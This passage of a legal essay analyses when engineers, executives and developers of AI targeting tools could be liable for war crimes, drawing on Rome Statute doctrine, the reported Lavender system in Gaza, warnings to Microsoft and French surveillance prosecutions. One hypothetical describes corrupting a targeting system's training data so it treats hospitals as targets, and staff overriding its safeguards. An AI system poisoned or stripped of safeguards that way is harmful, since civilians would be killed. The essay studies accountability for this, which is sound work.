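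In one of Coco's scenarios, an intelligence officer oversees a tool that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises its biases and its potential for misuse, and the government later uses the data to round people up. Coco says liability for aiding would depend on whether the court requires purpose. This may slightly understate the prosecution's difficulty, because awareness that a tool could be misused is less than knowledge that someone will misuse it. The officer might therefore have a defence even if the court required only knowledge.

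Someone must also have committed the crime. Machines have no criminal intent, so Coco argues that if a fully autonomous system did everything, there would be no crime for anyone to aid. AI targeting tools seem to avoid this problem because a person approves each attack. Rosa Villar Orero's *Contemporary accomplices?*, published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's law blog on 29 October 2026, discusses the position of these tools' suppliers under the Rome Statute.

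*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (Villar, 2026), a post on the blog Opinio Juris, argues that an operator who receives a finished target profile lacks the context needed to judge whether the attack is lawful, so the operator's approval is only a "nominal input". This could strengthen or weaken the case against a supplier. If the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen, the tool has in effect chosen the target, and its contribution to the attack is about as large as it could be. But a reviewer who honestly trusts the screen may have committed no war crime. The prosecution would then have to find a more senior commander who knew that the checks were a formality.

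Two recent proposals try to close this gap. Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, proposes presuming that commanders who authorise high-risk tools were reckless unless they can show due diligence. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, reject strict liability, meaning liability without fault, and want judges to adapt the rules on commanders and accomplices. Cho's presumption would help prosecute a supplier only indirectly, by making the commander's crime easier to prove. Prosecutors would still have to prove separately what the supplier knew.

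Article 25(3)(d), which covers contributing to a group's crime, may fit technology suppliers better. In Coco's example, a supplier who provides or maintains an AI system while aware that the client intends to use it for criminal activity may be liable.

A supplier who aims to further the group's criminal activity need not know which crime will result, but if the supplier only wants the fee, a general sense that the client is involved in something criminal would not be enough. Coco also stresses that the text requires a "group of persons", so it fits badly where a highly autonomous system acts without coordinated human direction.

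### An engineer and a chief executive

Suppose a firm sells an army a tool that scores people on how likely they are to be fighters and lists everyone above a threshold. One in ten people on the list is not a fighter. The engineer who set the threshold before the war knows this figure, but she understood that analysts would check every name. Months into the war, credible reports emerge that a group of officers is bombing listed people at home, knowing that the harm to families and neighbours is clearly excessive. The chief executive reads the reports and renews the contract. Assume that the prosecution can prove the officers' crimes and their use of the firm's list.

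The engineer knows from her figure that the list will include civilians. If the army attacked 100 people from it unchecked, and the errors were independent, the chance of hitting at least one person listed by mistake would be above 99.99 percent. But she does not thereby know that a crime will be committed, because a soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter does not mean to attack a civilian. The figure also measures errors in the list, not in the strikes, and the analysts may remove most of those errors. People who choose targets without software make mistakes too.

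The error rate becomes incriminating when combined with knowledge of how the army uses the list. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and orders strikes on everyone listed without checking, has accepted that some of the dead will be civilians. Coco notes that the Yugoslavia tribunal treated such recklessness as sufficient for the war crime of attacking civilians, while the Rome Statute's default rule requires intent and knowledge. A supplier who knows both the error rate and the absence of checks might therefore know of a war crime under the tribunal's case law, but not necessarily under the Rome Statute.

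On these facts the engineer is not guilty under any of the tests. She did not set the threshold to help anyone commit a crime, and she did not know that anyone would commit one. The test of conditional intent comes closest to being met, but a 10 percent chance that a listed person is a civilian is not the same as a considerable chance of a war crime. If she was foolish to trust the analysts, she was careless, but carelessness does not satisfy any of the tests.

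Her position changes if, during the war, the officers ask her for more names and tell her that nobody checks them, and she then lowers the threshold. She would very probably have conditional intent, and would meet the knowledge test if she also knew what the officers were doing to the people listed. Unlike the technician acquitted in the Zyklon B trial, she would have controlled something that affected who was killed.

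The chief executive faces a greater risk of liability, although he never worked with the software. His renewal can have assisted only later strikes, so the prosecution must show that the tool kept contributing. Under the knowledge test, a court could well find that he knew if the reports identified the unit and its use of the list, and he had no reason to think that the practice had stopped. Reports that the army sometimes bombs unlawfully would be much weaker evidence.

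Conditional intent is easier to prove against him. He had been told of a considerable chance that the crimes would continue, and he renewed without conditions. He might have escaped liability if he had first insisted on independent checks, seen evidence that they worked, and honestly believed that the strikes would stop. A letter of assurance from the same officers would not have helped him much.

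On the strict reading of the purpose test, he is probably not guilty, since he wanted the renewal and not the deaths. On the looser readings, he could be convicted if he knew that crimes would follow in the ordinary course of events. A charge under Article 25(3)(d) would avoid that dispute. It fits these facts well because the officers are an identifiable group and he knew their intentions from the reports.

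### Gaza and the warnings to Microsoft

The example resembles what journalists have reported from Gaza, with one important difference. *Corporate Responsibility and Accountability in Armed Conflict* (Gauld, 2025) recounts an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine that described extensive Israeli use of AI to identify and track targets. The magazine's sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said a system called Lavender had at one point marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Another system, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly signalled when a marked man had entered his home, and a third, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

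The Israeli military denies much of this. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target. No court has tested either account.

Unlike in the example, the army reportedly developed Lavender itself, so there may be no outside supplier of the list to prosecute. The allegations against American companies concern the underlying computing infrastructure. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had stored vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to their sources, this material had helped the military prepare air strikes. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource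 Centre's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft allegedly complicit in war crimes*, argues that the companies' partnerships with the Israeli military go beyond selling general-purpose tools. If she is right, the companies would find it much harder to defend their work as ordinary commerce.

Microsoft said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers. In September 2025, it said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report about the phone calls, and it disabled certain cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, though other contracts continued.

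Rights groups sent Microsoft and its executives a formal notice in December 2025 and a second one a year later, just before the company's annual shareholders' meeting. According to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026), the groups assert in the second notice that there is a "reasonable and credible basis" for concluding that the contracts contribute to genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They ask for an independent investigation of all contracts with the Israeli government that may contribute to violations, an end to any services that contribute to them, and the full findings on Unit 8200 that Microsoft had promised. They also accuse the company of "an unacceptable lack of urgency and transparency".

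These letters make it harder for executives to claim ignorance later, though they are not criminal charges and do not prove that Microsoft's services assisted a crime. An executive who received them and then signed a new contract could not say that nobody had raised the problem, but a prosecutor would still have to show which service helped with which crime. The September 2025 decision is evidence that management did not simply accept the risk, but also that the company could find out about misuse when it looked.

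### Surveillance cases in France and the United States

The closest criminal proceedings to a case over AI targeting tools are French cases against executives who sold surveillance systems. Amesys sold Muammar Gaddafi's Libya a system for monitoring internet traffic, and Nexa, a successor business, later sold one to Egypt. Human rights groups filed complaints alleging that the security services had used the systems to find opponents, whom they then tortured. In June 2021 investigating judges in Paris charged Philippe Vannier, the former head of Amesys, with complicity in torture in Libya. They charged three Nexa executives with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt, but appeal judges reportedly cancelled the Egyptian charges in late 2022.

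These criminal cases are not about war crimes or AI targeting, but the alleged help takes the same form. In both settings, an armed state uses software to identify whom to look for, and its agents then decide what to do to that person. A conviction over Libya would show that a French court can treat finding the victim as assistance with the violence that follows.

Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued the network equipment maker Cisco in the United States in 2011. They allege that Cisco designed parts of China's Golden Shield surveillance system to help the authorities identify and track believers, whom the police then detained and tortured. The defendants include John Chambers, the former chief executive. The suit is civil and does not concern war crimes. A federal appeals court revived it in 2023 and, as Hajdin notes, found growing support for knowledge as the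 international standard for aiding and abetting.

In January 2026 the US Supreme Court agreed to consider the more basic question of whether the two statutes behind the suit allow claims against those who only aided an abuse. That question concerns who can be sued for damages in American courts, so it does not determine whether a prosecutor in The Hague, Paris or Stockholm could charge an executive with aiding a war crime.

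## Developers as perpetrators when the operator lacked criminal intent

If a soldier honestly trusted his targeting software, he may have committed no war crime that its supplier could have aided. Suppose the software marks a truck as carrying fighters, and he believes it and fires, but the people inside are a family fleeing the front. Nobody who built or sold the software is then an accomplice, even if an engineer at the supplier knew that it often misjudged such trucks.

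The same problem can arise with an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. But the person who activated it may be guilty. Winter (2021), in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, cites the military lawyer Michael Schmitt's view that an operator commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by using a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants where the two are mixed. The supplier could then be an accomplice. The case is harder if everyone in the army honestly trusted the weapon, because a prosecutor would then have to charge the developer as the perpetrator.

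A developer who wanted civilians to die is fairly easy to treat as a perpetrator. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals and shelters for military targets. If corrupting the data counts as an "attack", the specialist is a perpetrator, much as if he had pulled a trigger himself. A developer who rigged a tool to deceive soldiers acting in good faith would also be a perpetrator, because Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute covers crimes committed through another person, whether or not that person is criminally responsible. Some scholars would extend this rule to crimes committed through a machine. Coco objects that an AI system is an instrument, not a person, but considers the developer a perpetrator either way.

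Winter expects few such cases, since programmers have little reason to make a weapon break the law and their colleagues would probably notice. A more likely defendant is a developer who did not want civilians to die but released the software knowing it might kill them.

### Which failures a programmer controls

Bo's *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* examines whether programmers can commit war crimes through autonomous weapons. She considers them only as perpetrators, because aiding and abetting would need a separate analysis. She admits that "programmer" is a simplification, since data labellers, component makers and many others help to build these systems.

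Bo opens with the March 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found failings by both the safety driver and Uber. Prosecutors charged the driver, but the criminal investigation of the company ended without charges. Bo sees the same tendency in debates about autonomous weapons, which concentrate on soldiers and commanders because programmers seem too far from the harm.

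Algorithm design is the risk most clearly within a programmer's control. Someone has to turn the rules of armed conflict, which depend heavily on context, into instructions for recognising objects and predicting behaviour, such as whether a person is surrendering. If the weapon attacks civilians because the design was inadequate, the programmer may be responsible.

Bad data are harder to blame on the programmer. If someone else mislabelled the training images, Bo would generally hold that person responsible, assuming the programmer could not foresee the mistake. Smoke and camouflage can also leave a system with poor data. She assumes that programmers do not yet know enough about the reliability of their data to owe a duty to check it, though she expects that to change. This is the weakest part of her scheme, because labelling errors are a familiar problem in machine learning and the people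 who train a model usually measure its mistakes. A programmer who never checked the labels for a weapon would struggle to argue that the resulting errors were unforeseeable.

An enemy may also jam the weapon's signals, feed it false data or disguise a target. Bo would hold the programmer responsible only if the interference was foreseeable and the weapon could have been protected against it. She considers lost communications and hard-to-predict changes in enemy tactics to be outside the programmer's control. But an army may ask programmers to adjust the target settings shortly before an operation, or even during it. A court would then have to ask what they could foresee about that particular attack, not just about the weapon in general.

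### From the code to the attack

The prosecution must also prove that the programmer's work caused the crime. The most likely charge is indiscriminate attack, which international courts have treated as a form of attacking civilians. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires that the attack cause death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute requires only that it be directed against civilians. Bo considers this difference irrelevant for programmers because in both cases a court must connect the code to something the weapon did much later.

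Under the usual test for causation, a defendant caused a result if it would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. This works well when one person shoots another. When hundreds of people built the weapon, the test covers far too many of them, since the attack might equally not have happened without the camera supplier or the official who signed the purchase order. It also does not resolve cases in which something else intervenes, such as a hacker or a careless operator.

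Bo therefore looks to national law for narrower tests. Under the Model Penal Code, an American template for criminal legislation, the test in cases of recklessness is whether the harm fell within the risk the defendant was aware of. Under some German theories, the test is whether the defendant created or increased a risk that the law was meant to prevent. She combines these with the idea that people are responsible for dangers within their own area of work. Under her proposal, a court can in principle attribute the crime to a programmer who could foresee the risk and whose role included preventing it.

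Suppose a drone identifies armed people by the shape of what they carry. Tests show that it also mistakes farmers with hoes for armed people, but the programmer responsible for fixing such errors releases it anyway. If the drone later kills a farmer because of this error, the programmer's decision to release it caused the death in Bo's sense. The colleague who wrote the navigation software did not cause the death, although the drone could not have reached the farmer without that code.

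The proposal depends on where the duty to prevent the risk comes from. Coco points out that makers of autonomous weapons typically owe no duty of care to the armies that use them or to the people they may hit. If the duty comes only from a job description, a company could divide the work so finely that no employee is responsible for preventing the error. A court could avoid this by asking who actually had the power to fix the software or delay its release. Even then, the court may be unable to reconstruct why the system selected a target. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that this may make it impossible to apply a causation test to some autonomous weapons systems (AWS).

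### Recklessness and the Rome Statute

A programmer who should have noticed a dangerous flaw but did not may be guilty of negligent homicide if it causes a fatal road accident, but Bo explains that negligence is not enough for a war crime. The programmer must at least have recognised the risk and taken it. Common-law systems call this recklessness, and it largely overlaps with conditional intent.

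Lawyers dispute whether recklessness, which the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted, is enough under the Rome Statute. Bo warns that excluding it would rule out programmers' responsibility in most expected situations, because few programmers will intend to kill civilians. This is a good reason to favor the broader rule, but it does not show that the treaty contains it. ICC judges require near certainty, which would exclude a programmer who merely took a risk.

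Knowing a weapon's error rate might sometimes amount to the near certainty required. A programmer who knows that a weapon is wrong about one target in ten can be practically sure that it will attack civilians, much as the engineer in the earlier example knew that her list would include them. Unlike that engineer, who was an accomplice, a programmer charged as a perpetrator would not also have to know about someone else's crime. The defence would reply that every weapon sometimes hits the wrong people and that every manufacturer knows it. This argument fails at some point between an ordinary failure rate and a weapon that hits people almost at random, but Bo finds no agreement on where. She asks whether an error rate of 50 percent would make a weapon indiscriminate, or only one of 70 percent.

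Prosecutors would still have to show that releasing such a weapon amounts to intentionally directing attacks against civilians. A programmer who expects mistakes can plausibly say she directed the weapon at fighters. The case would be more promising in a national court that accepts conditional intent.

### Code written before the war

Under the Rome Statute, a war crime must take place "in the context of" an armed conflict and be associated with it. But a programmer may have finished the code years before the war began, and may not have known who would use the software or where. Winter notes that developing weapons for possible future wars is not in itself illegal.

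Bo answers that programmers may write or update the software during the war, which makes the link much easier to prove. She also argues that their control begins with the programming and continues when their decisions take effect on the battlefield. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack provide some support for this in a 2014 article on developers' liability. In a passage that Winter quotes, they argue that as a weapon becomes more autonomous, its operator has less control and its software developers have more. Bo also cites them for the view that programmers can control what a weapon does in specific situations, not only its general range of behaviour.

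The argument is convincing for a company that keeps adjusting a weapon throughout a war, but less so for someone who delivered the code in peacetime and can no longer change it. That person's choices still affect what the weapon does, but "control" normally implies some ability to intervene. Prosecutors would probably have less trouble with an accomplice who helped before the war, because the perpetrator's crime is then the one that must be linked to the conflict. Charging the developer as a perpetrator removes the need for a guilty soldier, but makes it a bigger problem if the programming was done before the war.

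### Joint plans between developers and soldiers

Developers may also be perpetrators if they commit the crime jointly with others. ICC judges require a common plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime. Each defendant must also make an essential contribution, without which the crime would not have happened. In Coco's example, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city although it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. A data analyst manipulates the data to hide these mistakes, a software engineer overrides the safeguards, and the general authorises the strike. If they intentionally worked together on this plan, all three are perpetrators.

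This basis for liability would apply even if the soldiers who launched the weapon knew nothing, but the analyst and the engineer would need to have known what the plan would lead to. If the analyst hid the errors from the general to save a contract, the two would not share a plan to attack civilians, and the general might be among those deceived.

Winter proposes a broader route, the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise, which the Yugoslavia tribunal set out in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić. Under its extended form, a member of a group with a criminal plan is also liable for a crime outside the plan if it was a natural and foreseeable consequence and the member knew it was possible but went ahead anyway. Winter thinks the doctrine could apply to programmers in the armed forces and many at defence contractors, but usually not to those who write general commercial software.

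The shared plan must itself be criminal. Winter accepts that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough, yet says that military programmers and their army probably share the purpose of preparing to fight an enemy, which is usually lawful. A programmer who joined a plan to drive out an ethnic group would meet this requirement, but most weapons developers have joined no such plan.

The doctrine also fails to solve the problem of the honest soldier, because someone must still commit the further crime. Winter concedes that if the case against the operator fails, so does the case against the developer. For the same reason, Coco rejects the doctrine for crimes attributed entirely to a machine. Its legal basis is also weak. The ICC does not use it, and Scharf and Bazzy point out that the UN-backed tribunal in Cambodia refused to apply the extended form because it was not part of customary international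 law in 1975.

If the operator is guilty, aiding and abetting is usually the simpler charge against the developer. Winter dismisses that charge, arguing that the help must be specifically directed to a particular crime, but the Yugoslavia tribunal had dropped that requirement in 2014.

### Treating software as a subordinate

Military commanders can be liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. Scharf and Bazzy want judges to extend this rule to AI targeting tools by treating the software as a "digital subordinate". A commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design and test the software properly. Developers, procurement officers and operators would count as commanders of the parts of the system they influence. Since punishing software is pointless, the duty to discipline subordinates would apply to the people behind it.

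A "should have known" standard would make negligence enough for criminal liability. A developer who overlooked an obvious flaw could be guilty even though the soldier who trusted the software was not. Scharf and Bazzy argue that courts could apply this standard without a new treaty.

The main objection predates the proposal. Coco draws on Alessandra Spadaro's 2023 article *A Weapon Is No Subordinate* to argue that controlling a weapon differs in kind from commanding people. Coco adds that the rule requires the subordinates to commit crimes, which software cannot do. This objection seems decisive under current law.

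The analogy to command responsibility fits developers especially badly. A commander must have effective control, meaning the practical ability to prevent crimes or have them punished, but a developer may lose all access to the software on delivery. The Rome Statute also applies the "should have known" standard only to military commanders and people effectively acting as such. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. The "should have known" standard would therefore apply to a civilian engineer only if the court treated her as a military commander.

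Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people behind it as accessories. They say this would not require giving AI legal personality. But this version depends on pretending that software can commit a crime.

### Whether the gap matters

In a 2023 article, the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that autonomous weapons create a special accountability problem. He points out that wars fought by humans already leave many civilian deaths unpunished. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. He argues that the accountability gap should therefore worry people only if autonomous weapons make it larger. Heller expects these weapons to make fewer mistakes because they will identify targets better than humans do.

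Bo agrees that the gap already exists but not that it is inevitable. She also thinks the comparison between humans and machines is unsound, because armies mostly use the two together, and the errors of each can lead to errors by the other. A programmer's assumptions affect what the software recommends, and the recommendation affects what the soldier believes. Nobody has good statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's, and a machine that is accurate in tests may be less accurate on a new battlefield.

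Bo expects prosecutions to focus increasingly on failures of supervision and on which risks people could foresee. She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. In some aviation accidents, pilots still bore responsibility even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

Heller has a good argument against banning autonomous weapons merely because some of their mistakes would go unpunished. If the weapons killed far fewer civilians, that benefit could outweigh the loss of a few prosecutions. The argument is much weaker as an excuse for a particular developer. In Heller's missile example, the soldier is innocent as long as he did not suspect that the weapon might malfunction. A developer who releases a weapon after seeing test results that show it might malfunction cannot claim to have had no such suspicion.
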